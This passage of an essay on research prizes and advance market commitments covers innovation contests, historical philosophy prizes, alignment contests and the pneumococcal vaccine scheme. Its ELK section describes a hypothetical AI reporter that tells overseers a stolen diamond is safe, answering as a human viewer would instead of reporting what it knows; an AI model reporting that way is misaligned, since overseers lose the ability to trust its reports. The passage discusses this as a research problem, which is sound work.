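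In the programming contests that Boudreau and colleagues studied, adding competitors improved the best result on the more uncertain problems. On the others, competitors' reduced effort outweighed the benefit of having more of them. The study measured uncertainty by the number of fields of knowledge that a problem drew on. One problem was to calculate how many playing cards it takes to build an overhanging bridge of a given length from the edge of a table. It needed one piece of standard mathematics, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Another, about basketball tactics, combined geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and only 47 of the 338 programmers who opened it solved it.

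A funder can infer little about how many teams should spend two years on a research problem from a difference of five programmers over 75 minutes. An extra entrant uses about an hour of someone's time in the first case and perhaps $1 million in the second. Taylor's 1995 model of research tournaments accounts for these resources more directly, and he recommended an entry fee or a shortlist to limit duplicated work. The Royal Agricultural Society charged non-members a fee and refunded it if the judges considered the entry novel.

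The funder must also decide how to divide the prize money. Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021) randomly assigned people in a software contest to compete for one prize of $15,000 or for the same amount split among the ten best proposals. Challenge Works reports that about a third of each group submitted a proposal and that average quality was similar. But judges rated the proposals in the single-prize group as more novel, and almost all of the difference came from proposals by teams.

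A single large prize may encourage bold work when entrants have little to lose, but it may scare people away when failure would hurt them. Someone who loses a software contest has probably lost only some spare time, while a scientist who loses a grant may lose a salary. This difference may explain why such a prize can encourage bold work even though Manso found that exploration requires tolerance of failure.

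### Why teams spent ten times the purse

The 26 teams that competed for the Ansari X Prize spent at least $100 million in total, or roughly $4 million each on average. If every team had an equal chance of winning, the $10 million purse had an expected value of less than $400,000 per team. The prize money alone cannot explain why they entered, unless most of them greatly overestimated their chances.

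Kay found that teams also wanted publicity, credibility and a place in a future market. In the earlier example, if each entrant values the publicity and experience at $30,000, win or lose, the net cost of entry falls from $60,000 to $30,000. The same $1 million purse then attracts 33 entrants, who spend $1.98 million in total.

How much teams will spend beyond the prize money also depends on the subject. Spaceflight attracts investors and television coverage, but a funder that offers $1 million for a survey of moral judgements should not expect teams to spend $10 million from other sources.

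Kay concluded that the Ansari X Prize accelerated research already under way, while the Northrop Grumman Lunar Lander Challenge started work in a narrow field where there had been none. The lunar lander contest offered $2 million, and entrants and others invested an estimated $20 million. These conclusions come from case studies without a comparison group. Researchers also study famous successes more often than prizes that nobody won, so the case studies probably give too favourable a picture of prizes in general.

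Sigurdson (2021) used a comparison group to study the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for self-driving vehicles run by an American military agency. Taking part led to a lasting 31% increase in new research collaborations, especially between disciplines. This is evidence that the contest changed how people worked, but it does not show how much sooner self-driving cars arrived as a result.

### What recognition prizes do to a field

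A funder without a precise goal can reward good work after it appears, and these recognition prizes may influence what other researchers study. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) examined 405 scientific prizes awarded between 1970 and 2007, and compared the winners' topics with similar topics that had not won. In the five to ten years after an award, the winning topics had 40% more papers, 33% more citations and 37% more newcomers than the similar topics.

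The matched comparison accounts for many differences between the topics, but prize committees may have recognized which topics were about to grow. The number of papers may also have grown faster than knowledge did, and many of the newcomers presumably left other subjects. A funder trying to build up a neglected field might welcome that shift, but would have little control over which questions the newcomers chose.

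The Great Exhibition of 1851, at London's Crystal Palace, offers similar evidence. Moser and Nicholas (2013) found that technologies that won medals there had 40% more later patenting than entries that did not win. They attribute this mainly to publicity, which drew other inventors to promising areas. As with the farm machines, those inventors could expect to sell what they made.

### Khan's objections and the state of the evidence

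The economic historian Zorina Khan is more sceptical of prizes. In *Prestige and Profit*, she examined several thousand prizes that Britain's Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850. The society at first refused to reward patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a patent and a prize. Those with something valuable to sell typically chose the patent, so the prizes tended to miss the most commercially valuable inventions.

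This objection is weaker for research that nobody can sell, because the researchers can't choose a profitable patent instead. But a strong mathematician with an offer of a grant or a company salary could still ignore a risky prize and leave it to people with fewer alternatives.

Khan also argued in 2015 that organizers of prizes in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries often made arbitrary and biased decisions, with little transparency. The Royal Agricultural Society reduced this risk by testing machines, and its engineer invented an instrument to measure the force needed to pull a plough. Khan's criticism applies more strongly to funders that have no such test, because they must rely more on their judges.

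A July 2026 review by Challenge Works acknowledges a lack of robust evidence on the effectiveness of inducement prizes, and says that only a limited number of studies convincingly compare their results with what would have happened otherwise. Challenge Works has delivered more than 100 prizes and sells its services in this field, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem. The review opens by calling prizes "a proven tool to spur innovation", but its later, more cautious assessment fits the evidence better.

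The review recommends prizes when the funder can define a clear goal but is unsure how to reach it. Wright's theoretical advice is similar, and the TopCoder results give this approach some support. Williams (2012) considers prizes better suited to targeted technological problems than to basic research or chance discoveries. None of these studies directly compares a large modern prize with a grant programme of the same cost, so funders choosing between them must still rely mostly on theory.

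### The proof and the dataset

A prize for the first entrant to reach a target suits the proof, because automatic checking leaves little room for the arbitrary judging that Khan describes. Nobody knows which branch of mathematics will provide the answer, so the funder has good reason to let anyone enter. Checking another submission also takes almost no work.

The funder should first ask mathematicians to check the formal statement, because a mistake in it could let someone win $1 million with a trivial proof. Setting the purse is harder, because no one can tell whether an entrant has a 5% or a 10% chance of proving an open conjecture. In the earlier example, $1 million attracts nobody at 5% but 11 entrants at 10%.

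A funder can start with a modest prize and raise it until people enter, since it pays nothing until someone wins. Mathematicians might wait for a larger reward, but they risk losing to a faster rival. Smaller prizes for intermediate results would help teams that run short of money and give them a reason to publish partial progress. But the funder can offer these only if it can tell in advance which intermediate results matter.

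Many entrants would probably be university mathematicians who already have salaries, so a modest prize might be enough to interest them. But much of their work on the conjecture would replace work on other problems. The funder would need to believe both that the prize would produce a proof sooner and that the conjecture was more important than those problems.

A prize for the finished dataset would be wasteful. Suppose a team must interview 1,000 people in each of fifty countries at $20 an interview, for a total of $1 million. To attract four teams with equal chances of winning, the funder would have to offer at least $4 million, four times the cost of one survey, and the three teams that didn't win would each lose $1 million. Additional surveys could help check the first, but the funder could order those directly.

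The design of the questionnaire is uncertain because a question about whether a doctor should tell a patient's family the diagnosis may mean different things in different languages and health systems. The funder could hold a contest for the design alone. Each team would design a questionnaire and test it in two countries for $60,000, and survey specialists would choose the best one by a deadline.

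The winner could then carry out the full survey under contract. Che, Iossa and Rey (2021) model a similar scheme, in which the main reward for a valuable idea is an advantage in winning the contract to implement it, and the funder adds a cash prize only when the idea is valuable enough. If the survey contract were worth $240,000 to the winner after costs, four teams with equal chances could break even without a cash prize.

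Four teams may be enough, because much of the work is familiar to survey firms. The judges could ask respondents in the pilot studies to explain each question in their own words, and mark down a questionnaire that people misunderstood. They could do this without deciding whether anyone's moral judgements were correct.

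## What happened when prizes were offered for alignment and for moral questions?

A prize for the values question would have to go to an argument, because no proof checker or field test can verify the answer. Sponsors have offered prizes for arguments for more than 250 years. European academies announced a question, collected essays that carried a motto instead of the author's name, and gave a medal to the best one. AI organizations have run similar contests since 2017, usually with cash prizes.

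### Rousseau, Kant and Schopenhauer

In 1749 the Academy of Dijon, a provincial French society, offered a prize for an essay on whether the revival of the sciences and arts had helped to purify morals. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, then a little-known writer on music, read the question in a magazine on his way to visit his friend Denis Diderot in prison. His essay argued that learning had corrupted people, and it won in 1750. Rousseau later wrote that he became another man when he read the question, which is a strong claim that the prize prompted work he would not otherwise have done. Friends of Diderot said that Diderot had suggested the answer. Either way, the judges deserve some credit for choosing an essay that attacked the learning their academy existed to promote.

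The judges did worse four years later, when Rousseau entered again with an essay on the origin of inequality that political theorists still teach. They stopped reading it because it was too long, and gave the prize to an abbé named Talbert, whom hardly anyone reads now.

The Prussian Academy of Sciences in Berlin asked whether philosophers could prove the first principles of theology and morality as clearly as the truths of geometry. In 1763 it gave the prize to Moses Mendelssohn, who argued that such principles can be as certain as geometry but are harder to grasp. Immanuel Kant came second, arguing that philosophers had not yet settled even whether reason or feeling supplies the first principles of morality. The Academy thought his essay nearly as good as Mendelssohn's and printed them together. The ranking is less surprising given that Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* was still eighteen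 years away and that he described his prize essay as short and hastily written.

The Royal Danish Society of Sciences offered a prize for an essay on the source and foundation of morality and received only one entry. The essay, by Arthur Schopenhauer, argued that the foundation was compassion, and in 1840 the Society refused him the prize. It said he had failed to prove his case and had misunderstood the question, which it had meant to be about the connection between ethics and metaphysics. It also took offence at his abuse of recent philosophers, including Hegel. Schopenhauer published the essay anyway and advertised the refusal on the title page.

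By later reputation, the judges picked the lasting work in one of these four contests. But the losing essays also reached readers, so a wrong decision did less damage than in a grant round, where a rejected project may never happen. The academies got most of their value from asking a good question, and the medal mainly gave people a reason to answer it by a deadline.

But these contests are famous because famous philosophers entered them. Academies ran hundreds of others whose winners are now forgotten, so a funder shouldn't expect a prize on a moral question to produce work like Rousseau's very often.

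### The AI Alignment Prize, 2017 to 2019

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, paid for the AI Alignment Prize and launched it in November 2017 with Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev. They asked for technical, philosophical and strategic ideas about alignment and accepted blog posts as well as papers. They didn't specify a problem to solve, so the prize was closer to Maurer and Scotchmer's blue-sky prize than to a targeted one.

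In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) reported more than 40 entries, "much more than we dared to hope for". They tripled the planned $5,000 pool, but interest soon fell.

| Round | Entries | Awards | Minimum pool | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2017 | over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 | about $375 |
| Jan–Apr 2018 | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 | $405 |
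| Apr–Jun 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $833 |
| Jul–Dec 2018 | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The organizers paid out $60,000 in all. (LessWrong's wiki gives a total of $50,000, but its own figures for the four rounds also add up to $60,000.)

Over the year, the number of entries fell by three quarters even though the average payment per entry rose fivefold. Under the simple model of entry from the previous section, this decline should have corrected itself, because each remaining entrant had a better chance of winning. One reader made this argument to the organizers and urged them to continue. Potential entrants couldn't see how many rivals they would face, but they could read the previous round's results, which evidently didn't persuade them to enter.

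The list of winners may explain part of this. Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner won or shared eight of the seventeen awards. Garrabrant and Kosoy worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that already paid them to study alignment. One entrant said that newcomers were probably discouraged because the winning work looked more polished than anything they could hope to produce. Others had concluded that the prize rewarded people who would have done the same work without it.

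Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) first tried a longer deadline, thinking that two and a half months was too short. When that failed too, they closed the prize in *Announcement*, saying that participation had slowed from round to round and that the prize was not worth continuing in its current form. In the discussion that followed, one organizer said that the prize had offered little money or prestige. He thought prestige mattered more but did not know how to supply it, and expected that ten times the money would mostly attract bad entries. He still considered the prize a good way to spend money. It mainly took time, and he did not enjoy running a project that wasn't growing.

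Some of the $60,000 seems to have produced additional work. Garrabrant's winning post in the first round, a classification of the ways pursuing a proxy can defeat the real goal, had sat one-fifth written in his drafts folder for months. He said he would probably not have finished it without the prize, and that finishing it got him writing in public. Kosoy won $7,500 in the third round for an essay setting out her research agenda. She said that without the prize she would probably have written it much later or not at all, because she disliked publishing anything without a substantial theorem. In both cases, the prize led someone who already had ideas to write them down. Turner developed his first winning idea in his spare time, at five to ten hours a week, while studying for a degree, but he had other reasons to work on it, including a job application and a class project.

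The second round produced a clearer case of paying for work that would have been done anyway. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave the $5,000 first prize to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper on how AI systems that learn from rewards can become misaligned. A reader asked what the point was of rewarding a paper that was already in progress when the contest began. Someone on the funder's side replied that good work on alignment should reliably earn money, whatever had prompted it. If the organizers paid only for work the prize had prompted, every winner would have to make it look as if the prize had prompted theirs.

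This is a reasonable defence, but it depends on researchers expecting more prizes. Someone who needs six months to develop an idea won't start work for a contest that closes in ten weeks and may never be repeated. One commenter thought that sponsors should commit to awarding prizes for a substantial time, because promising outsiders might need to see more than a year of them before responding. The prize closed after about a year, so this was not tested.

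### Eliciting latent knowledge

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit that Christiano later founded, gave entrants a much more specific task. Its contest in early 2022 was about "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

In one thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the video will look normal, but the system's internal calculations may still represent the theft. The developers therefore train a "reporter", a component that answers questions about the room. They want its answers to reflect those calculations, but it may instead learn to answer as a person watching the video would. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers whenever the person is right, so ordinary training can't separate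 them.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed the known counterexamples, which are imagined situations that defeat a training method. Entrants had to propose a method that survived all of them. A proposal that forced the judges to think of a new counterexample would earn at least $5,000, even if it didn't solve the problem. ARC offered up to $50,000 for a proposal it had not considered, if the proposal was promising enough or took a new idea to defeat.

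Sam Marks, for example, proposed penalizing a reporter whose answers change sharply when the world has barely changed. Suppose the thief puts up the picture a little faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it appears between two frames of the video. The diamond's fate is much the same on the ninth and tenth attempts, but a reporter that imitates a human viewer will say "stolen" on the ninth and "safe" on the tenth, and this sudden change would expose it. ARC answered with a system that stores its knowledge as sentences. Adding the word "not" barely alters what is stored but reverses the meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would also change sharply. Because this objection was new, the proposal qualified for a prize, and Marks received $20,000, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*.

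Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000. The number and quality of the proposals surprised ARC, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to it. But most explored approaches ARC had already considered, and entrants converged on the same ideas more often than it had expected. About 90% of the submissions fitted into a handful of families.

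The $274,000 would look expensive if ARC had been buying only new ideas, but it had other aims. According to the rules, a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, and *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* said that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. A proposal that reinvents a known idea is useful for hiring because it shows that a newcomer can reason as the staff do.

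Even with a definite standard, ARC had to judge whether a counterexample was new or an old one in a different form. It admitted that it had made many fuzzy decisions, that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no time to correct mistakes. It was strict in at least one respect, withholding $15,000 from Holden Karnofsky, whose proposals were good enough to win, because he sat on its board.

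A funder could copy this format for the values question by publishing the standing objections to each familiar answer and paying for any principle that avoided them all. One such objection is that an AI that always defers to the majority may help oppress a minority. Judging would be harder than in the ELK contest, where everyone could agree that a method had failed if the AI knew the diamond was gone and said it was safe. In ethics, people who face an awkward case can accept the consequence and keep the principle. Judges who disagree about when a majority may overrule a minority will also disagree about whether the objection succeeds.

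### Essays on wisdom and on the future of AI

AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term effects of AI, ran an essay contest in 2024 that had no such standard. Entrants wrote about how AI might come to do wise or philosophical thinking, and what could go wrong. Cotton-Barratt's *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* defined philosophy as trying to find answers by thinking, "without the ability to observe answers". This definition fits the values question well, although the contest was about how to automate such thinking, not what the answers should be.

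The judges looked for an important topic, good analysis or new ideas, clear writing, and something they wanted others to build on. Cotton-Barratt announced $25,000 in prizes: $10,000 for first place, $5,000 for second, $2,000 for the best essay in each of four categories, and $500 for each of four runners-up. For the main prizes, the judges were to read the essays without knowing who wrote them, as far as feasible.

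AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* reports that the competition drew ninety entries and that the judges changed the planned prizes. They agreed more on which four essays were best than on how to rank them, so they split $20,000 among the four according to their average ratings, awarding $7,000, $6,000, $4,000 and $3,000. They used the other $5,000 for ten runners-up because many more essays seemed to deserve something. They dropped the category prizes because many essays belonged in several categories.

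The flatter schedule better reflected how little the judges could distinguish between entries, and it paid out the same total. But Rudolf Laine, who came first, received $3,000 less than the announced first prize. The rules allowed the judges to split prizes in a tie, but this was not quite a tie. AI Impacts said it had tried not to break any commitment that entrants might reasonably have relied on. Sponsors who expect judges to disagree this way would do better to announce a pool and let the judges divide it.

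Unusually, AI Impacts published the judges' criticisms alongside their praise. Laine had argued that much wisdom consists of habits drawn from past experience, as when people follow a tradition that works but don't know why it does. Bradford Saad, a philosopher at Oxford, found this persuasive and nominated the essay for a top prize. David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thought that wise people differ from unwise ones mainly in reasoning openly about when to trust such habits. He recommended reading Laine's essay alongside a runner-up in which Oscar Delaney argued against making AI systems "wise" at all.

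Linh Chi Nguyen, who studies how AI systems make decisions, thought that the second-placed essay, by Thane Ruthenis, deserved a top prize but did not want people to read it without "a strong critical lens". A judge can overestimate an essay's originality even when the author's name is hidden. Saad recognized many of this essay's interesting ideas from a particular online community, and said he would have greatly overestimated its originality if he had never read that community's work.

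The contest produced plausible ideas more than finished research. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, wanted work in this area to improve the concepts, reason soundly and connect with experiments. He estimated that the essays did one to one and a half of these on average. The rewards were also small, averaging about $280 if an entrant spent a week on an essay. Saad came away more convinced that big theoretical insights about automating philosophy are extremely hard to find, but more hopeful about narrower work.

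Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, had paid much more. Its 2023 AI Worldviews Contest asked for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. These are forecasting questions, but as with normative questions, nobody could check the answers by the deadline. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft 2023) reports 135 submissions and six prizes of $25,000 to $50,000, totaling $225,000.

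The judges rewarded some conclusions they did not endorse. They sometimes liked an entry because it argued for a view they rejected clearly enough that others could answer it more easily. Judges of moral essays could do the same, as the Academy of Dijon perhaps did in 1750. Schukraft wrote that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. He also said, in a reply on the forum version of the announcement, that the winning entries had not changed the judges' views very much.

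Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament in which forecasters and experts had debated the risks of human extinction. Schukraft called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to the organization's views on AI. The tournament had finished before the contest opened, so the $225,000 offered in the contest brought in nothing that Open Philanthropy valued as highly as work that already existed.

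### Rewarding published philosophy

The American Philosophical Association's AI2050 prizes reward work that is already published. One early-career and one established researcher each receive $10,000 (Schmidt Sciences, *APA announces new AI2050 prizes*). The 2025 winners were Raphaël Millière of Oxford and Mathias Risse of Harvard (American Philosophical Association, *APA announces Fall 2025 prize winners*, 2025). Risse won for a chapter on moral status and political membership in a future shared with advanced AI.

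Millière's paper comes closest of the winning entries to the values question. Developers commonly train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Millière argues that these norms can conflict, and that current training may give a model superficial habits of response instead of a way to resolve the conflict, a weakness that bad actors can exploit. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Associate Professor Raphaël Millière awarded APA AI2050 Prize for Early Career Researchers*, the selection committee praised his technical knowledge and his treatment of deep normative issues.

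Risse's chapter came out in 2023, before the Association first invited submissions in 2024, so the prize cannot have prompted it. Millière already held a fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, which also pays for the prizes. The $20,000 therefore paid for no research directly, though that doesn't count against the committee's choices. The prizes may still lead to research later. Jin and colleagues found that scientific topics grew after their leading researchers won prizes, and a young philosopher choosing between AI and medieval logic might notice that the main professional body in American philosophy now honours work on AI. The AI Alignment Prize did not have that prestige.

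### Do prizes need checkable answers?

Delaney, the runner-up who objected to wise AI, returned to the subject of contests in July 2026 with *AI safety prizes*. He generally favours prizes when the funder cannot predict who will succeed but can easily verify success, and when publicity is welcome. He is keenest on prizes for hardware that would let one party check how another is using its AI chips, because engineers can specify such a device in detail. He ranks methods for controlling an untrustworthy AI in the middle, since a funder could pay for the best score on a benchmark. He is pessimistic about specifying precisely what would count as solving alignment, and thinks AI policy is probably a bad fit because policy ideas are harder to judge than to come up with.

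He also sees two advantages in paying later. A donor with fast-growing investments could keep the money invested until someone wins, and by then AI systems might help with the judging. A reader replied that the first advantage disappears if researchers could earn the same return, because they would value the delayed prize correspondingly less.

The contests support much of this. Judging was so much work that an AI Alignment Prize organizer named time as the main burden, and ARC had no time left to correct its mistakes. The contest whose task was easiest to check also drew the most entries, but it offered more money than most of the others, so nobody can tell how much each factor contributed.

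But Delaney's objection applies mainly to large prizes with one winner. The AI Impacts judges could not agree on a ranking, but they did pick four essays out of ninety and explain what was wrong with each. Judgment of that kind is good enough for dividing $25,000, but it would be a worrying basis for awarding $100 million. Delaney mentions smaller and more subjective options, such as annual awards for the best alignment paper, though he doubts that they are the best use of experts' time.

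He also warns that entrants will write what they expect the judges to like. This is hard to avoid even when the sponsor invites disagreement. The winners of the Worldviews Contest were more sceptical about AI risk than its sponsor, but the sponsor had asked people to challenge its views, so their scepticism doesn't show that they were independent. A sponsor of moral essays who asks for bold disagreement will get some, but won't know which entrants believe what they wrote.

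### The case for an enormous prize

Some people drew the opposite lesson from the early contests and wanted prizes hundreds of times larger. In autumn 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, considered a widely advertised prize of tens of millions of dollars or more for solving open problems in alignment. The aim was to attract brilliant mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists who had never worked on the subject. The investigation took about sixteen hours, and its author called it very preliminary.

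The estimate started from the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems. The author guessed that people had spent 7 million hours on these problems since 2000, compared with about 3.1 million hours on all AI safety research up to 2022. A reasonably successful alignment prize might attract one-fortieth as much work as the Millennium Prizes, or 175,000 hours, which would add about 5% to the safety total. A $100 million prize would then cost roughly $570 per hour of work, and a $1 billion prize roughly $5,700.

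The ELK contest was much cheaper by this measure. If each of the 197 proposals took a 40-hour week, the contest attracted about 7,900 hours of work at $35 an hour, excluding ARC's own time. The 40 hours is a guess, but even at ten hours a proposal the price would be only $140 an hour. The contest also attracted people new to the research, so a sponsor can reach outsiders without spending $100 million. But ARC had already thought of most of what they proposed. Outsiders who spend a week on a problem may mostly rediscover the obvious approaches, and part of the argument for a huge prize is that it might persuade a few exceptional people to work on it for years.

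A large purse alone probably wouldn't give an alignment prize the appeal of the Millennium Prizes. Rethink Priorities noted that much of their appeal comes from the problems' standing among mathematicians, and that large purses are only weakly linked to prestige. It wanted a question that nearly all alignment researchers accepted and that someone could clearly show they had solved. It considered the lack of such a question the main obstacle, and warned against a contest in which winning means that "these five alignment researchers think your proposal will work."

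The values question fails this test even more clearly than alignment does. Rousseau was the kind of outsider that Rethink Priorities hoped to attract, and the Academy of Dijon reached him by offering a gold medal and advertising it in a magazine. But in 1754 its judges chose the abbé Talbert over him, and they would have given Talbert the money if they had been awarding $100 million.

### A prize with a grant attached

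Delaney suggests combining push and pull funding to help researchers who can't afford to work on the chance of a prize. Cambridge Digital Minds, a group at the University of Cambridge that studies whether AI systems could have minds and interests of their own, has designed a contest along these lines. Its *Inter-AI Morality Prize* is about how AI systems will treat one another, and how they should. If AI systems can be harmed and come to outnumber people and animals, most wrongs could one day be ones that AI systems do to each other.

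The call is scheduled to open in late November 2026 and close on 1 May 2027. The three prizes are $20,000, $10,000 and $2,500. Entrants submit 1,500 to 5,000 words without their names, and the judges assess originality, usefulness, rigour, clarity, and relevance to the moral status or welfare of AI. Judges do not score entries by their current students, recent co-authors or close collaborators. Anyone aged 18 or over can enter, except people connected with the organizers or judges.

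Entrants may also add a plan of up to 300 words for further research, with a rough cost estimate. Cambridge Digital Minds expects follow-on grants of $10,000 to $300,000 per project. Entrants who win no prize can still receive a grant if their essay and plan show promise.

This gives the funder better evidence than an ordinary grant application does. The Alignment Project's reviewers had to start from a short proposal and a list of past work, whereas a philosopher unknown to the panel can send Cambridge Digital Minds a sample of the research itself. A funder can learn more from an essay than from a promise to write three papers, especially about whether someone can frame the question well.

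Offering grants alongside prizes repairs a weakness of prizes for researchers. They risk only the few weeks it takes to write an essay, and can ask for money in advance for work that takes years. The largest grant is fifteen times the first prize, so an entrant with a serious project has good reason to enter even if someone else is likely to win. It should also matter less if the judges rank the essays badly, since under these rules Rousseau, who lost in 1754, could still have received money to write his next book.

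The arrangement also partly addresses additionality. Entries must not have been published before the call opened, so the prize can't go to an old chapter, as the Association's prize can. Someone could still submit an existing unpublished draft, but Garrabrant's example suggests that getting people to finish their drafts can be worthwhile. The grants may help more, because they matter most to people who have no salary for this research.

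Blind reading stops judges from favouring their friends, but they may still favour conclusions they share. The grants also bring back some of the difficulties of push funding. Cambridge Digital Minds has not committed to any number of grants, and says it may pass entries to a funding partner, which may have its own priorities. An entrant who wants $300,000 may therefore hesitate to argue that AI systems have no welfare and that the whole subject rests on a mistake. Schopenhauer lost partly because the Danish Society thought he had answered a different question. Still, the AI Impacts judges gave Delaney $500 for telling them that they had asked the wrong question.

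## Can an advance market commitment buy research that is not a product?

An advance market commitment (AMC) is another form of pull funding, but it pays for each unit of a new product that somebody takes, whereas a prize pays once for an answer. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed it in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, because most of the people at risk are too poor to pay prices that would cover a drug company's research costs. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, then developed a detailed proposal for "a market not a prize", in which several firms could share the money and better vaccines could win more of the sales. In its malaria example, donors would pay $15 a dose for the first 200 million people, creating a market worth $3 billion.

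Donors chose a different disease for the first trial. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus. The World Health Organization estimated that this bacterium was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an international body that funds vaccines for poorer countries, launched the scheme in 2009.

### The terms of the contract

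The donors first needed a "target product profile", which specified what a vaccine had to do. An independent committee decided whether each vaccine met it, so a donor who regretted the promise could not get out of it by finding fault with the product.

The quantity was 200 million doses a year, the projected need of the 73 eligible countries. Each manufacturer offered to supply part of that for ten years and received a proportional share of the $1.5 billion.

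Manufacturers could charge at most $3.50 a dose, known as the tail price. Gavi paid this with a contribution from the country receiving the vaccine. *Global Financing and Long-Term Technical Assistance for Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis* reports that the contribution could be as little as $0.20. Donors added a subsidy of $3.50 on each of the early doses, so the manufacturer received $7.00.

Gavi gives the example of a firm that offers 50 million doses a year, a quarter of the target, and so earns a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. At $3.50 a dose, that money subsidizes about 107 million doses, 21% of the 500 million that the firm will deliver in ten years. The firm receives $7.00 for each subsidized dose and at most $3.50 for each of the rest, for a total of about $2.1 billion, or an average of $4.25 a dose. Gavi also reports a real contract from December 2011, in which GlaxoSmithKline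 agreed to supply 18 million doses a year and secured 9% of the fund, or $135 million.

Later contracts changed the split. UNICEF (2024), which buys the vaccines for Gavi, describes the $7.00 as a tail price of at most $3.30 plus a subsidy of up to $5.00. Presumably a firm that accepted a lower tail price could receive a larger subsidy on its early doses.

### Why promise before anyone builds the factory?

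Suppose a vaccine factory costs $400 million to build and can then make 500 million doses at $2 each. The firm needs $2.80 a dose to break even. But once the factory is built, a buyer can offer $2.10, and the firm will lose less by accepting than by closing, though it still loses $350 million. A firm that expects this will build a smaller factory or none at all. Economists call this a hold-up problem, and donors can avoid it by committing to a price before the firm invests.

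*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains why the form of the subsidy also matters. If donors paid $3.50 on every dose, $1.5 billion would cover about 429 million doses. A sole supplier would collect all of it in about 21 years by making 20 million doses a year, or in just over four years by making 100 million. Building the bigger factory would bring the subsidy sooner but not increase it. Under the pneumococcal contracts, a firm offering 20 million doses a year could earn only $150 million of the subsidy, while one offering 100 million could earn $750 million.

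*Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) uses a formal model to show that the best design depends heavily on how close the product is to market. When a vaccine is close, donors mostly need to get enough factories built, and they know less than the firm about its costs. When the vaccine hasn't been invented, donors need to encourage research and may not know whether the technology can work. Dividing the money among several suppliers helps keep later prices down but leaves less for the first one to succeed, which matters more when the product doesn't exist yet.

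The country's contribution also matters more when the target is distant. An invention can meet every technical requirement and still be something nobody wants. If countries have to spend a little of their own money on the product, donors are less likely to pay for a useless one.

### Three vaccines and 150 million children

By early 2020, manufacturers had developed three vaccines for the scheme and health workers had immunized more than 150 million children. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the scheme saved 700,000 lives. The three economists helped design it, so they were partly assessing their own work, but they acknowledge that nobody knows what would have happened without it.

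Their best comparison is with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi supported that vaccine over a similar period without an AMC. The pneumococcal vaccine, which had one, reached the world average for coverage in Gavi countries almost five years faster. At the rotavirus vaccine's rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. But this compares only two vaccines, which may have spread at different speeds for other reasons.

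The pneumococcal vaccine commitment also provides little evidence about invention, because the donors deliberately chose a product close to market. One vaccine was already on sale in rich countries when they made their pledge, and others were in late trials. The scheme could therefore show that a commitment speeds up supply, but hardly that it produces inventions. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) found that only one new vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, arrived during the scheme, and that the effect on research was limited. Serum had also received substantial push funding.

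Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, is a more encouraging case. The government ordered $29.2 billion of vaccines, including 100 million doses from Pfizer before anyone knew whether its vaccine would work. The first vaccine arrived sooner than analysts had expected. But firms already knew that demand would be enormous, and they built on decades of publicly funded research. Nagar and colleagues conclude that AMCs need push funding alongside them.

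Critics also thought the pneumococcal vaccine cost too much. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF Access Campaign 2020) argued that the designers might have set a lower price ceiling if they had had data on manufacturers' costs. Kremer and colleagues reply that paying too little can be much worse than paying too much, because firms might refuse to take part and children would die. Under their assumptions, a ceiling of $3.50 was better than one of $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk of refusal. They concede that at least one firm would probably have accepted less, since both original suppliers stayed when the price fell to $2.90. In June 2020, Serum agreed to supply its vaccine at $2 (Gavi 2020).

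Donald Light, a health policy researcher, estimated the cost at $4,722 per child saved and argued that donors could save more lives by extending older vaccines, such as those for measles and polio, to children who still lacked them. His calculation is hard to trace, but the scheme's totals give a similar figure. By early 2020, Gavi had committed about $1.24 billion in subsidies, and three doses each for 150 million children at up to $3.50 a dose would add almost $1.6 billion. Dividing the sum by 700,000 lives gives about $4,000 a life, before the cost of giving the injections. Neither figure measures what the AMC added, because Gavi would probably have bought some of the vaccine without it. But Light's comparison is a fair challenge to any AMC, since donors could always spend the same money on more of something that already exists.

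### Frontier and the price of a ton

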